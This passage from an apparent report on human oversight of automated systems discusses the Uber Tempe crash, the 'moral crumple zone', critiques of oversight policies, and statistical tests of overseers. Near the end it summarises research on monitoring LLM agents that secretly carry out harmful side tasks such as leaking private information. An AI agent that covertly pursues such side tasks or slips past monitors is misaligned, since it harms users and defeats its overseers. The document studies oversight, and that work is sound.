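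The best-documented failure of this kind outside an experiment happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

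The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between treating her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its predictions of her path changed too. About 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay then to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, so the warning to the operator sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. At 39 miles an hour, the car covered about three and a half metres in that time.

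The operator had been looking at her phone for about a third of the trip, and she looked back at the road about a second before the collision. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In its statement of probable cause, the board listed her failure to monitor the road first. It also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture.

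In terms of the five questions, the Tempe operator had a working brake and could probably have seen the hazard, but she had very little time and the system gave her no useful prompt. Some months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, so one person had to watch the road and attend to the system's display. Managers could have checked recordings from inside the car for phone use but rarely did.

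The crash is weaker evidence about the vigilance decrement, because someone who looks at a phone has chosen to do something else and may still be able to keep watch. Participants in the four-hour supervision experiment were often distracted, so such behaviour should have been predictable.

### Do oversight duties protect people or shift the blame?

Only the operator was held criminally responsible for the Tempe crash, although the safety board found that the company had contributed to it in several ways. Critics of human oversight fear this division of responsibility. In 2019, a local prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

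Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in her analogy the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over suddenly and misunderstood the situation. Accounts of both accidents stressed human error, although the design of the equipment had limited what the operators knew and could do.

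These cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but a few well-known accidents are not enough to estimate how often it does. The Tempe operator is also an imperfect example because she had some control and was not using it. Elish's argument applies most clearly to someone who watches as instructed and still has no realistic chance of catching the fault, such as the guard with a five-second veto.

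Official statements do not settle which person is responsible. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official places responsibility for the lawful use of AI tools on "the human operator and the chain of command", not on the software. This could mean the soldier at the display or the commander who chose the system and set the length of the watch. The White House memorandum gives more support to the second reading, since it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations at every level of command.

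*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that they have two main flaws. First, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies require. Second, requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

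However, there is evidence that overseers catch some errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who screened reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decided which to investigate. An algorithm gave each case a risk score, but a technical fault caused some incorrect scores to be displayed. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong.

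Those workers were in a much better position than a guard with a veto. They had the caller's account and other records, so they could judge a case without the score. They considered one case at a time, and nothing happened until they decided. The mammogram readers described earlier had similar advantages, yet working with the AI made them overlook many of the cancers it missed. An important difference may be that the child-welfare workers received a doubtful score to question, while the readers received no mark on those cancers. Neither study isolated this difference, so this is only a plausible explanation.

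Research on AI agents, software that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, offers a little more evidence about prompts. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect agents that secretly did something harmful alongside their assigned task, such as leaking private information. An automated monitor examined records of the agents' actions. The best arrangement with human reviewers sent them only the cases the monitor had flagged, which increased the share of harmful cases detected by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

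This arrangement resembles the referral policy for simulated radar and has the same weakness, since the reviewers cannot catch harmful behaviour that the monitor misses. The reviewers also worked from records, so the experiment does not show whether someone watching an agent live could stop it before it leaked anything.

The two sides of the dispute are closer than they seem. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to submit both to public review, but he does not propose removing people from every decision. The child-welfare study defends one arrangement in which people had the information and time to disagree with the algorithm. The evidence from guards and drivers supports Green's demand for evidence, because telling people to watch a system does not give them more time to act or make a hidden fault visible.

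An organisation could test an overseer by staging faults without saying when they will come and counting how many the overseer stops in time. The overseer would have to catch 29 staged faults in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of a given kind of fault, and 299 in a row to show that they catch at least 99%. At one staged fault per eight-hour shift, which would keep faults rare, these tests would take 29 and 299 shifts. Staging faults more often would save time, but the result could overstate how well the overseer does in real work, where faults are rarer.
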